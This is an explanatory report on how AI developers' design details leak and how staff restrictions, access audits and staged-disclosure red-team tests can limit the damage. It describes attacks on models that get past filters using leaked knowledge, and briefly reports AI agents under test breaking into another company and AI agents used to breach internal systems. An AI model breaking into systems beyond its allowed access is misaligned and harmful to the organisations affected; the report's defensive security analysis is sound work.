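In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The incident shows that design details can leak through staff discussions even when the model weights do not.

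Employees may also copy files. In March 2024, a US grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, that he had moved confidential information from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working for two companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The secrets concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, so they would help someone build a similar data centre but would be of little use for making a Google model give a wrong answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the case as a risk from former employees, but Ding copied the files while he still worked at Google.

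Elon Musk's company xAI similarly alleged in a civil suit in August 2025 that an engineer had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving to join OpenAI. The complaint gives only xAI's side, and the suit is about competition.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of its Mythos model before it was ready to announce it. A misconfigured content system left details of the model in a database that anyone could open, and Fortune was the first to report on them. The lapse may have alerted people who hunt for unreleased models, but there are no reports that it helped the Discord group that gained access in April. Anthropic had already made the name public by the day the group got in.

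The most elaborate alleged leak involves a recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI fired an engineer and reported the matter to the FBI, which was still investigating when prosecutors brought a charge in October.

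CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a later filing in which prosecutors allege that the engineer installed the device on 28 September, modified it so that no data would pass between it and the television, and encrypted what it recorded. People often discussed unpublished research in the room, and OpenAI's executives met government officials there around that time. Investigators also found photographs on the engineer's phone of at least one other concealed recorder.

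It isn't clear whether any recording left the building. Notes that investigators attribute to the engineer suggest he planned to collect the devices before leaving the company. But prosecutors allege that he had also researched how to listen live, which would have let him hear meetings without retrieving them.

The engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. The complaint doesn't allege spying. A judge ordered him held without bail on 19 October and set the next hearing for 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors cite his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They leave open whether he meant to help a foreign government, advance his own business prospects, or both, and say that more serious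 charges may follow. His lawyers deny that he was likely to flee and point out that he had a US citizenship interview scheduled.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would instead collect what people said, which the statement doesn't cover.

Anthropic gave a similar list after another incident that same month. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary based on a single source, describes how outside researchers at Cathedral Systems used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and messages between staff. Anthropic said that the researchers hadn't accessed source code, weights or customers' conversations with its Claude models, and that it had shut down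 the access on the day Cathedral reported it. The notes and messages could still have contained details of how its models work, as the theft from OpenAI's forum shows.

### Did anyone attack a model afterwards?

Nobody has publicly linked any of these leaks to an attack that deceived a model or got past its filters. This is limited evidence of safety, because an attacker who uses a leaked detail has no reason to say where he got it. When a prompt gets past a filter, the developer usually can't tell whether its author found the weakness by trial and error or heard about it from an employee.

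The public cases are also a skewed sample. Copying a file can leave a record, and someone may find a recorder, but a stranger who draws a remark out of an engineer leaves no such evidence. The list of known incidents might therefore look the same whether elicitation is rare or as serious a threat as RAND's specialists believe.

The table leaves out disclosures staff may have made on purpose, such as the alleged leaks for which OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024.

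| Route | What leaked | How firm is the account? | Known attack on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of how its technology works | Press report | None |
| Google engineer copying files | Secrets about AI data centres | Conviction in January 2026 | None |
| xAI engineer copying files | Confidential files about Grok | Allegation in a civil suit | None |
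| Anthropic's misconfigured content system, March 2026 | The existence of Mythos and some details about it | Press report by the outlet that found it | None |
| Breach at Mercor combined with a contractor's access, April 2026 | Naming conventions and file locations | One press report, with a demonstration; Anthropic confirmed an investigation | Unauthorised use of Mythos; no known attempt to fool it or take its weights |
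| Recorder in OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 | Possibly conversations; unclear whether any recording left the building | OpenAI confirmed the device; the case against the engineer is an allegation | None |
| Cathedral's access to Anthropic's systems, October 2026 | Meeting notes, staff messages and personnel data | Anthropic confirmed the access, according to a news summary | None |

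## Which restrictions on staff reduce leaks, and what do they cost?

An organisation can tell fewer people about a model, control what those people send or say outside, prepare them for strangers who try to get information from them, and mark its documents so that it can trace who leaked one. These measures range from some that cost almost nothing to having researchers live next to the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them into five levels according to the adversary each level should stop, but a measure is easier to judge by its effect on leaks.

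### Telling fewer people

Under a need-to-know rule, people get only the information their work requires. In its lightest form, managers and team leaders decide who receives a design document, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. Under compartmentalisation, the organisation sorts its secrets into fixed compartments, lists who has access to each one, and gives each a codeword that doesn't hint at its contents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of compartments to each organisation, but suggest, for example, separating new architectures from methods of processing training data, or research prototypes from working products.

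A company can also restrict information on a subject across all its projects. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, a non-profit whose evaluators work inside the company, except on subjects such as model architectures.

At the bank, the analysts who review held payments need to know the amount above which the bank holds a payment, but not the name of the base model. The contractors who label past payments don't need to know either. Because the engineers, and perhaps the vendor, need to know both, the bank can shorten the list of people who know the base model but can't make it very short.

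The length of that list matters a great deal, though not in proportion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone who knows a detail has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 0.995, so with n holders

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

| People who know | Yearly chance that each one leaks | Chance of at least one leak in the year |
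|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 91.8% |
| 139 | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

Halving the access list from 1,000 people to 500 still leaves a leak very likely, so a modest tightening of access achieves little if one leak is enough to do the damage. The alternative, in the last row, is to train staff. Training would have to make each of 1,000 people fifty times less likely to leak to do as much good as cutting the list to 20, which is hard to imagine.

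Even with only 20 people, the chance of at least one leak rises to 39 per cent over five years. The chance is higher if some of them leave and are replaced, because those who leave still know the secret. If the bank replaces five of the 20 every year, 40 people will know it after four years.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that people leak independently. Suppose the 1,000 holders work in 50 teams of 20, and each team's knowledge leaks all at once or not at all, because one stolen password opens the team's shared folder. If each team has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in the company falls from 99.3 to 22 per cent. In the extreme case, one badly configured server exposes a detail no matter how many people know it, so shortening the list doesn't help. Some holders are also more likely to leak than others. The 20 who stay on the list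 may be the senior people a spy would most want to target, and if each of them has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 33 per cent instead of 9.5.

Dividing a secret among staff changes both how likely a leak is and how much it reveals. If the bank splits its training recipe in two and gives each half to a different group of 20 people, the chance that at least one half leaks within a year is 18 per cent, nearly double the chance for a single group that knows everything. But the chance that both halves leak is only 0.9 per cent. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how useful half the recipe would be to an attacker, and on whether the attacker could work out the rest, as a stranger could identify the base model from a job advertisement and a remark at a trade fair. The bank can't split the name of the base model in this way.

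### Controlling what goes out

The simplest rule tells staff which channels they may use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would prohibit sending sensitive insights by text message, personal email or messaging apps that the organisation doesn't manage. Companies do enforce such rules. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. One of them told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that the company had cited his contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". All three dispute OpenAI's account.

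Stricter organisations also keep personal laptops and phones off the systems that hold insights, ban USB drives, and block screenshots and copying into outside programs. These rules would make it harder for an engineer to move thousands of pages of files to a personal account, as the convicted Google engineer did, but they don't affect what staff can remember.

Reviewing papers, blog posts and conference talks before they go out is one of the few measures that address what staff say and write. It might have stopped the bank's engineer from naming the base model on stage, but only if the reviewer knew that the name mattered. A reviewer looking for secrets could easily approve the name of a model that anyone can download, so someone has to decide beforehand which details are sensitive. Review also can't cover the speaker's answers to questions after the talk.

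Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce publication review only at their fourth level, alongside travel restrictions and searches at the door. This seems late for gray-box attacks, since the fraudster in the audience is an amateur and needs no skill to read a public slide. A bank could have one informed colleague review slides without adopting anything else at that level. The framework allows this because its levels aren't meant as a checklist.

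### Preparing staff, and letting them go

Training on elicitation warns researchers that adversaries may be trying to get technical details out of them. It is cheap, and it helps in conversations in corridors and hotel bars, where software can't prevent leaks. If the bank's engineer knew that strangers sometimes guess wrong on purpose so that an expert will correct them, she might not correct the guess.

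Confidentiality agreements deter leaks through the threat of penalties for the person responsible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the agreements to name algorithmic insights explicitly, and at higher levels the compartment too, so that an employee can't later claim to have thought a technique was general knowledge. They present the agreements as a supplement to technical controls. An agreement can't deter someone who doesn't realise he is disclosing anything, or stop an outsider with a stolen password.

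When an employee or contractor leaves, the organisation should promptly cancel every account and door pass, recover its devices, get confirmation that no data remains in personal accounts, and remind the person of any continuing obligations. Only the reminder deals with what the person remembers, so these steps protect the bank's files much better than the name of its base model. Where the bank can change a detail, such as the score at which it declines a payment, doing so after a departure would be more reliable than any promise to keep it secret.

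### Marking the copies

An organisation can put a different invisible mark in each recipient's copy of a document, so that it can tell whose copy leaked. The mark is lost if the leaker retypes the text or describes it over the phone, which is how a short technical idea would probably leak.

In a canary trap, the organisation varies a few details between copies, such as a parameter setting, and watches for which version leaks. This can work even if the leaker paraphrases, because the content itself differs. Two versions of each of five details give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, enough to give each of 20 holders a different one. If the leaker repeats only one of the five details, that still narrows the search to about half the group. But two colleagues who compare their copies will notice the differences, and tracing a leak to one copy doesn't prove that its owner was the leaker, since someone else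 may have read it.

Canary traps can also harm the work, because an engineer who trains a model with a deliberately false setting may waste weeks. The alterations therefore have to be in details that nobody will use, and a knowledgeable thief may not bother to pass those on. If he does, they might at least mislead the recipient.

Tracing happens after a leak and can't make the leaked detail secret again. It can prevent leaks only through deterrence, so staff need to know that the organisation marks its documents, and even then it won't deter anyone who leaks by accident.

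### RAND's five levels

The five insight security levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework are cumulative, and each builds on RAND's corresponding level for protecting weights. A developer can choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | Some of the measures for staff | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that name insights; macros switched off in office software | Very little |
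| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Need-to-know sharing; training on how adversaries target staff; exit procedures | Very little |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Compartments with codewords; no personal devices for AI research; screening of new recruits | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Two people needed to open the most sensitive insights; publication review; remote work only from approved places | Likely to change how the organisation works |
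| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | One top compartment per person; no remote work on insights; government clearance or an equivalent check | Security comes before keeping systems running |

A developer that stops at level 2 has measures against careless talk but falls short of the level RAND considers necessary against a malicious insider. RAND defines each of the first four levels as a system that can "likely" stop its adversary, but it defines the fifth more cautiously, as a system that someone could plausibly claim would do so.

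The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed about the first two levels. They also agreed that compartmentalisation is essential and that personnel measures deserve investment. At the higher levels, they argued about physical defences such as shielded rooms and, more heatedly, about measures that slow research and change a company's culture. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't estimate what the theft of any particular insight would cost its owner, so their framework can't settle the argument.

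### One request at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invent a company to show how the boundaries tighten. One team there has found a training recipe that needs far less computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, selects training data and needs to know how the data affects the recipe's efficiency.

With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it on her laptop. At level 1, the company has secured its systems and logs the exchange, but anyone who can log in can still open the recipe. Any one employee's account is therefore enough for an attacker.

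At level 2, Dr Chen has to ask her manager, who asks the leader of the other team. The leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and leaves out the techniques. At level 3, the recipe is in its own compartment, so someone cleared for it writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because it has never recorded a transfer between these two compartments.

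At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and Dr Chen's copy carries a mark that identifies it as hers. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server her team uses still can't read the recipe. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who aren't cleared for the technical content forward her request, two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and her team receives it on a storage device at a designated handover point.

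In this story, an attacker who gets into Dr Chen's account at level 2 or above obtains only a summary. The higher levels mainly stop more capable attackers from getting around the boundary. The attacker still learns something from the summary, since how a recipe responds to data may itself be worth knowing.

The story covers the attacker's losses in more detail than Dr Chen's. From level 2 onwards, she depends on someone else to judge what is relevant to her work. If the summary omits an odd result that she would have recognised as a fault in the data, neither team may discover the fault. At level 5, she can't even phone the summary's author to ask about a strange figure.

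### OpenAI's tents and its shared code

OpenAI seems to have kept some projects strictly compartmentalized while giving staff unusually open access to much else. According to a former engineer's account in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, the company grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in roughly a year and ran almost entirely on Slack, a messaging service. Growth on that scale can mean that hundreds of people know a secret shared with "everyone on the project", even though not all employees could read every channel.

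SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted a system called "tenting". Only staff "read in" to a project could see its code and data, and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that only they could discuss it. OpenAI had developed its reasoning model o1 this way. One person complained that "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began giving people access to only the parts they needed. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to any specific breach.

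OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or store of files, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. Reuters cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said this had long worried some employees.

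OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains only some of its code and none of its weights or critical model details. It also said it had since restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed. Both accounts could be largely true if OpenAI restricted access to a few flagship projects and left the shared code open to staff. They still differ on how sensitive the shared code was, and outsiders can't check.

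The size and disorder of the shared repository may once have protected it, since a thief would have had trouble finding anything useful. AI agents can now search that much material. According to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the repository. This resembles level 1 in the story of Dr Chen, where one employee's account gives access to far more than that employee needs.

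### Assistants that have read everything

AI assistants can also undermine a company's need-to-know rules, especially if they have learned from all its files. Fortune (2026) describes this problem for intelligence agencies, and one interviewee called it a Catch-22. An assistant that has seen enough to do its job also "knows too much".

An AI assistant that can search internal documents is a leak risk even if it learned no secrets in training. According to a court filing reported by NDTV, the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and identify which executives would probably meet ministers there. A need-to-know rule would have to cover the tool as well as the documents, limiting each search to what the user is allowed to read.

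To address this, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict the use of sensitive insights as training data, starting at level 2. At level 4, they would also bar developers who work with such insights from using coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. An AI company could presumably run its own assistant instead, but the bank would probably have to install one on its own computers or do without.

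### How good is the evidence?

Neither RAND's levels nor the reports about OpenAI measure how many leaks any restriction prevents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set the levels by comparing how capable their specialists thought each adversary was with how strong the specialists thought the defences were, then adjusting the measures where the two didn't match. The levels therefore reflect what informed people expect to work. None of the accounts of tenting covers whether OpenAI had fewer leaks afterwards.

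One incident gives some direct support to need-to-know restrictions. In 2023 a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's messaging system. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker got only into channels open to the whole company, NDTV reports. If that is right, anything staff had kept to restricted channels stayed safe, and using those channels more might have protected some of what the hacker took. But this is the company's own account, and one case isn't enough to tell how much a general policy would achieve.

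Comparing recorded leaks before and after a new rule is a poor test of whether it works, because the rule often changes the share of leaks the organisation detects. Imagine a company that has ten leaks a year and detects two. It tightens access and starts tracing documents, and the next year it has six leaks and detects five. Leaks have fallen by 40 per cent, but recorded leaks have more than doubled. A company that restricted only its messaging channels might record fewer leaks simply because staff had moved their conversations to private phones.

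Elicitation training would be easier to test than some other measures because a company wouldn't have to wait for a real leak. It could plant a harmless invented detail in several teams, train half of the teams on elicitation, and then send friendly strangers to conferences to see how many people in each half give the detail away. Results from other industries would also help, to the extent that their secrets resemble those about a model. For example, a rule that keeps customer records off USB drives may work very well, but its success wouldn't show whether an engineer will name a base model in conversation.

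### What the work loses

The reports on tenting agree that it slowed OpenAI's work. SiliconANGLE adds that it made collaboration between teams harder, and City AM says that it frustrated some teams, but neither gives a figure. Building better defences also takes up staff time. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same report, thinks competition is now so intense that AI leaders value speed above security, even when the threat is a hostile state.

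Restrictions can also make people repeat each other's work. If the bank's fraud team spends six months on a design that fails and tells nobody, the team that detects money laundering may spend another six months on the same design. Knowledge of failures is especially easy to lose. Colleagues can ask about a successful method once it appears in a product, but a failed one may be recorded only in notes that people outside the compartment can't read.

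Letting fewer people read a design also makes it less likely that someone will find a flaw. Suppose, again for illustration, that each reader has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a certain weakness. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 87 per cent with 100 readers and 18 per cent with 10. The chance of a leak is calculated the same way, so it also falls when there are fewer readers. The two chances don't have to fall equally, because the organisation chooses who keeps access. If the 10 remaining readers are specialists with a 20 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one finds the weakness is 89 per cent. A sensible need-to-know list would therefore include a few people whose job is to criticise the design, even if they don't need it for anything they are building.

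Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the level 5 rules are a particular problem for AI research, because they confine each person to one top compartment, while researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. They also expect the secure buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers to take years to arrange, so a company that waits until it needs them will go without them for a while.

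Some restrictions burden particular groups of staff. Level 5 limits the most sensitive insights to staff cleared under a single country's system, rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals, and may require staff to live on site. City AM connects the fear of espionage with concerns about xenophobia in technology companies, where many engineers are of Asian descent. A company that applied such rules widely would lose some researchers and might find others harder to recruit, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a fairly open research culture to attract staff.

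Most of these restrictions would be excessive for the bank, and even a light rule can do harm if it keeps information from staff who need it. If the bank hides the name of its base model from its own security staff, they won't know that a newly published attack on that model may work on the bank's system, even though a fraudster who heard the engineer's talk will know this.

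## What should regular audits check, and why at every level of access?

An organisation that restricts what its staff can see or say has to check from time to time that the restrictions work. A promise of regular audits "regardless of access level" can mean two things. In an access audit, which checks people and their permissions, it means that nobody is exempt, including contractors, executives and system administrators. In an attack test, where testers try to fool or misuse the AI system, it means that they test with black-box, gray-box and white-box knowledge.

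An organisation can pass an audit of its access records and still fail a test of the model itself. A bank, for example, may have a complete record of who has seen its fraud model's design, while the model still fails against anyone who learns that design.

### Who can open what

An access audit centers on the access review, a periodic check of who can reach which information, whether they still need it, and what they did with it. The bank would first list the details it wants to protect and find everywhere each one appears. The name of the base model might be in the code, the project slides, a contract with the vendor and an old chat channel. The auditor then lists everyone who can open each of these, asks the person responsible for the detail to justify each name, and removes access for anyone whose need isn't justified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments to reduce both the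 number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. An auditor can count both at every review and compare them with the previous counts.

Audits should cover senior and technical staff as well as contractors and junior staff, because senior and technical staff often have more access. Executives may keep broad access that they rarely use, and anyone who steals an executive's password gets all of it. An administrator who manages permissions may be able to grant himself access and then delete the record, so someone outside his team has to review his account.

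The auditor should also log in and test what each type of account can open, because a list of permissions can be wrong. The contractor's login that reportedly opened Claude Mythos Preview came with no permission to use that model. Reading the list would not have revealed the gap, but logging in as a contractor and entering the model's address might have.

How often to check depends on how long a problem can be allowed to last. Let T be the time between checks and p the chance that a check catches a problem that is there. If the problem starts at a random time and stays until someone catches it, then

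average delay before detection = T × (1/p − 1/2)

If audits are T days apart, the next one comes T/2 days after a lapse on average, and each audit that misses the lapse adds another T days. Suppose a bank reviews accounts every 182 days and forgets to close the account of a contractor who has left. If reviewers always notice such accounts, it stays open for 91 days on average. If each review catches only half of them, the average rises to 273 days.

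The formula doesn't apply to misuse that ends before anyone looks. The group that got into Mythos had reportedly used it for about two weeks when the press revealed the intrusion. With a review every 91 days, the chance that one falls within a given 14-day period is 14/91, or about 15 per cent. Periodic reviews are good at finding permissions that should have ended long ago, but someone has to watch the logs continuously to catch a short intrusion.

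### What the sweep at OpenAI caught

In a physical sweep, security staff search rooms for hidden devices. Scripps News' *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the recorder in its executive conference room during a regular sweep on 30 September 2026 and worked out that it had been there for about two days. Judged by how quickly it found the device, the sweep worked very well.

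But prosecutors now allege that the recording went on for much longer. In a court filing of 23 November, they said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, from the Romanian outlet Antena 3, relays a Financial Times story and puts the total at more than 160 hours. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

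The two accounts can both be true if he used another recorder earlier in the month, or took the same one away and put it back. OpenAI's security staff found a second recorder in his bag on 5 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). If both accounts are true, OpenAI caught one device within two days but took most of a month to catch the person recording its meetings. An insider who knows when sweeps happen can remove a device beforehand, which reduces p in the formula to zero. Sweeps at irregular times would make this harder.

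OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), so someone who examined only the card might have concluded that nobody had recorded anything. Prosecutors now say that the engineer apparently uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, a file-sharing service. If so, the recordings left OpenAI's control, which earlier filings had not established.

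Bugging the room was also inexpensive. The Los Angeles Times describes the device as a small commercial circuit board with a microphone and camera sensor, sold on Amazon for $24, though OpenAI called it sophisticated. Sweeps are therefore worth considering even for a company that doesn't expect to interest a foreign intelligence service. Staff who search only for radio signals could miss a recorder that saves to a memory card and transmits nothing, so they also need to search the room physically, including behind the television.

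### Warning signs in the records

OpenAI could have noticed other evidence before the sweep. The Korea Times reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use the room. He had also asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and people's calendars. Antena 3 reports that he repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, about the company's meetings with Saudi organisations, including a visit on 9 September, three weeks before the sweep.

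These signs are much easier to interpret once someone has found a recorder. Plenty of innocent people walk past conference rooms and look up calendars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of a company's 3,000 employees is spying. An alert on unusual questions about meetings has an 80 per cent chance of flagging him, but it also flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 30 people. The chance that any one person on the list is the spy is then

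0.8 / (0.8 + 30) ≈ 2.6%

If a separate alert on unexplained visits to the executive floor is equally accurate, and innocent people set off the two alerts independently, only about 0.3 innocent people on average will set off both. The spy has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent chance of setting off both, if his two chances are also independent. The probability that a person flagged twice is the spy rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.3), or about 68 per cent. Combining records can therefore turn two nearly useless alerts into a good reason to investigate, but it also misses the spy more often. The independence assumption is optimistic, because an assistant who arranges executives' meetings would set off both alerts every day. The company would therefore have to compare people with others who do similar work.

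OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was planted, so it installed one after the discovery, and that camera later filmed the engineer checking behind the television. An audit procedure should therefore cover what to do with a suspicious find, since removing it at once and announcing the discovery may warn the person who planted it.

### Logs, and what leaves no log

Log analysis means examining computer records of who opened, copied or sent what. The alleged theft from xAI shows both the value of log analysis and one way to defeat it. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*, xAI alleges that its engineer copied the files to at least one personal system three days before he resigned on 28 July 2025, then signed a statement that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies.

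xAI reportedly discovered the copying about two weeks later, when it reviewed its logs. The timing is less certain than the allegation itself, because The San Francisco Standard recounts the alleged copying and a written confession but not how xAI found out. If it is right, xAI knew before 19 August, when the engineer was due to start at OpenAI. But the files would already have been on his own system for two weeks, which was plenty of time to read or share them.

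The complaint also accuses him of deleting his browser history and system logs, and of renaming and compressing the files. If xAI still found the copying in its logs, it presumably had a second set that he couldn't reach. An auditor should check that such a set exists and that administrators can't edit it undetected. The signed statement, which xAI says was false, is a reason to check the logs of departing staff rather than take their word.

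Logs don't record what people remember or say to others. The bank's engineer could name the base model on stage without opening a file that day. So an auditor who finds nothing unusual in the logs can report that nobody seems to have copied the files, but can't rule out that someone leaked their contents.

Auditors can partly make up for this by having someone who doesn't know the bank's secrets try to work out the base model from staff talks, job advertisements, public code and blog posts. If that person succeeds, the bank learns that the secret is already out, regardless of who revealed it. The search can't rule out a leak, though, because someone may have revealed the model's name in a private conversation.

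### Checking the tools

Staff and outsiders may also reach model details through faults in an organisation's internal tools. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in the report carried by NDTV, that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of such tools. Among them were sandboxes, closed-off environments in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews, but the report does not give their frequency.

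An engineer may have every right to change a sandbox and accidentally open a path to the internet while doing so, which a review of permissions wouldn't reveal. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Reuters report on the incident shows what a test environment may have to contain, though it doesn't link the break-in to the missing reviews. Because staff keep changing the tools, someone needs to check each significant change and periodically check the whole tool.

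The same review should cover chat systems and AI assistants. Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive model details, according to NDTV, while Anthropic's description of the data mentioned business contacts and basic account records. An auditor who checks only where weights and source code are stored would miss such channels. At the bank, the auditor could log in as a junior analyst and ask the internal assistant which public model the fraud team started from. If it answers, restricting the original documents has done little to protect that information.

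### Testing with more knowledge at each stage

Even after a thorough access audit, the bank can't be certain what outsiders know, so it shouldn't assume they know nothing when it tests the fraud model. A black-box test measures how the model performs against attackers with no inside knowledge. A model that passes could still fail against the man who heard the engineer's talk.

The bank would learn more from a staged-disclosure test. Testers first attack with only an ordinary outsider's access. The bank then gives them one detail at a time, lets them redesign the attack, and records the success rate at each stage. The results below are invented, and each assumes 200 attempts to get a fraudulent payment approved.

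| What the testers know | Successful attempts | Success rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether each payment goes through | 8 | 4% | – |
| Also the base model | 30 | 15% | 11 points |
| Also how the defence works | 120 | 60% | 45 points |
| Everything, including the weights | 132 | 66% | 6 points |

If the bank had stopped after the black-box stage, it would have reported that the model blocks 96 per cent of attacks. The later stages show that most of this protection depends on attackers not knowing the defence. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the bank should repair the defence, and guard its details closely until then. Access to the weights adds only 6 points for an attacker who knows the rest, so securing them better would do little to stop this kind of fraud, although it might stop a competitor from copying the model.

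The bank can also combine the results with its doubts about what has leaked. Suppose it thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that a typical attacker knows nothing, a 30 per cent chance that he knows the base model, and a 5 per cent chance that he knows the defence too. The success rate it should expect is

0.65 × 4% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.05 × 60% = 10.1%

This is two and a half times the black-box figure. The probabilities are guesses, and the bank may not agree on them, but reporting 4 per cent is also a guess because it assumes that nothing has leaked.

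The size of each jump depends on the order in which testers receive the details. Suppose another group learns the defence first, without the base model, and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Knowing the defence then adds 16 points by itself (from 4 to 20) and 45 points for testers who already know the base model (from 15 to 60). Knowing the base model adds 11 points by itself and 40 for testers who already know the defence. Averaged over both orders, the defence adds 30.5 points and the base model 25.5, for a total of 56. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The base model is nearly as important as the defence, although it added only 11 points in the table, because each makes the other more useful.

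Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since two details give four combinations and seven give 128. The bank could concentrate on details likely to leak together, such as everything on one set of slides or everything one contractor knows. The access audit helps identify these groups by showing who holds which details.

The bank should give testers the same amount of time and computing power at each stage. Otherwise it can't tell whether better results come from the new detail or the extra effort, a problem that also affects Nasr and colleagues' results. Testers who have already attacked the model for a week will also probably do better in the second week, even if they get no new detail. To account for this, the bank could have a second group continue without the detail for comparison, or randomly assign different groups to different stages.

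Chance also affects the measured success rates. With 200 attempts, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points either way at a success rate of 4 per cent, 5 points at 15 per cent, and 7 points at 60 per cent. The jump of 45 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the last jump, of 6 points, could be. The bank should also record how many payments the testers needed and whether its staff noticed the attack, because an attack that succeeds only after thousands of declined payments is less worrying than one that works first time.

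If attacks succeed less often when testers know more about the model, the testers have probably made a mistake, since an attacker can always ignore the extra information. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists it as a warning sign when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because the defence may only have made gradients hard to use. Testers would then need to improve the white-box attack before anyone relies on its result.

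A staged test could also justify fewer restrictions. If the success rates had been 4, 5 and 6 per cent at the first three stages, the bank would have little security reason to stop its engineers from discussing the base model and the defence, although it might still have commercial reasons.

### The case for giving auditors more access

The best-known argument for going beyond black-box tests is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). The paper covers audits of AI systems in general, including checks for bias and dangerous abilities, and draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

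They argue that an auditor who can only send inputs will see a tiny fraction of what a system might do, and may never try the rare input that triggers a failure. He can also only test the system as a whole, so if a filter blocks his prompts, he doesn't learn what the model behind it would have answered. And when he finds a failure, he has little evidence about its cause, which makes it harder to fix.

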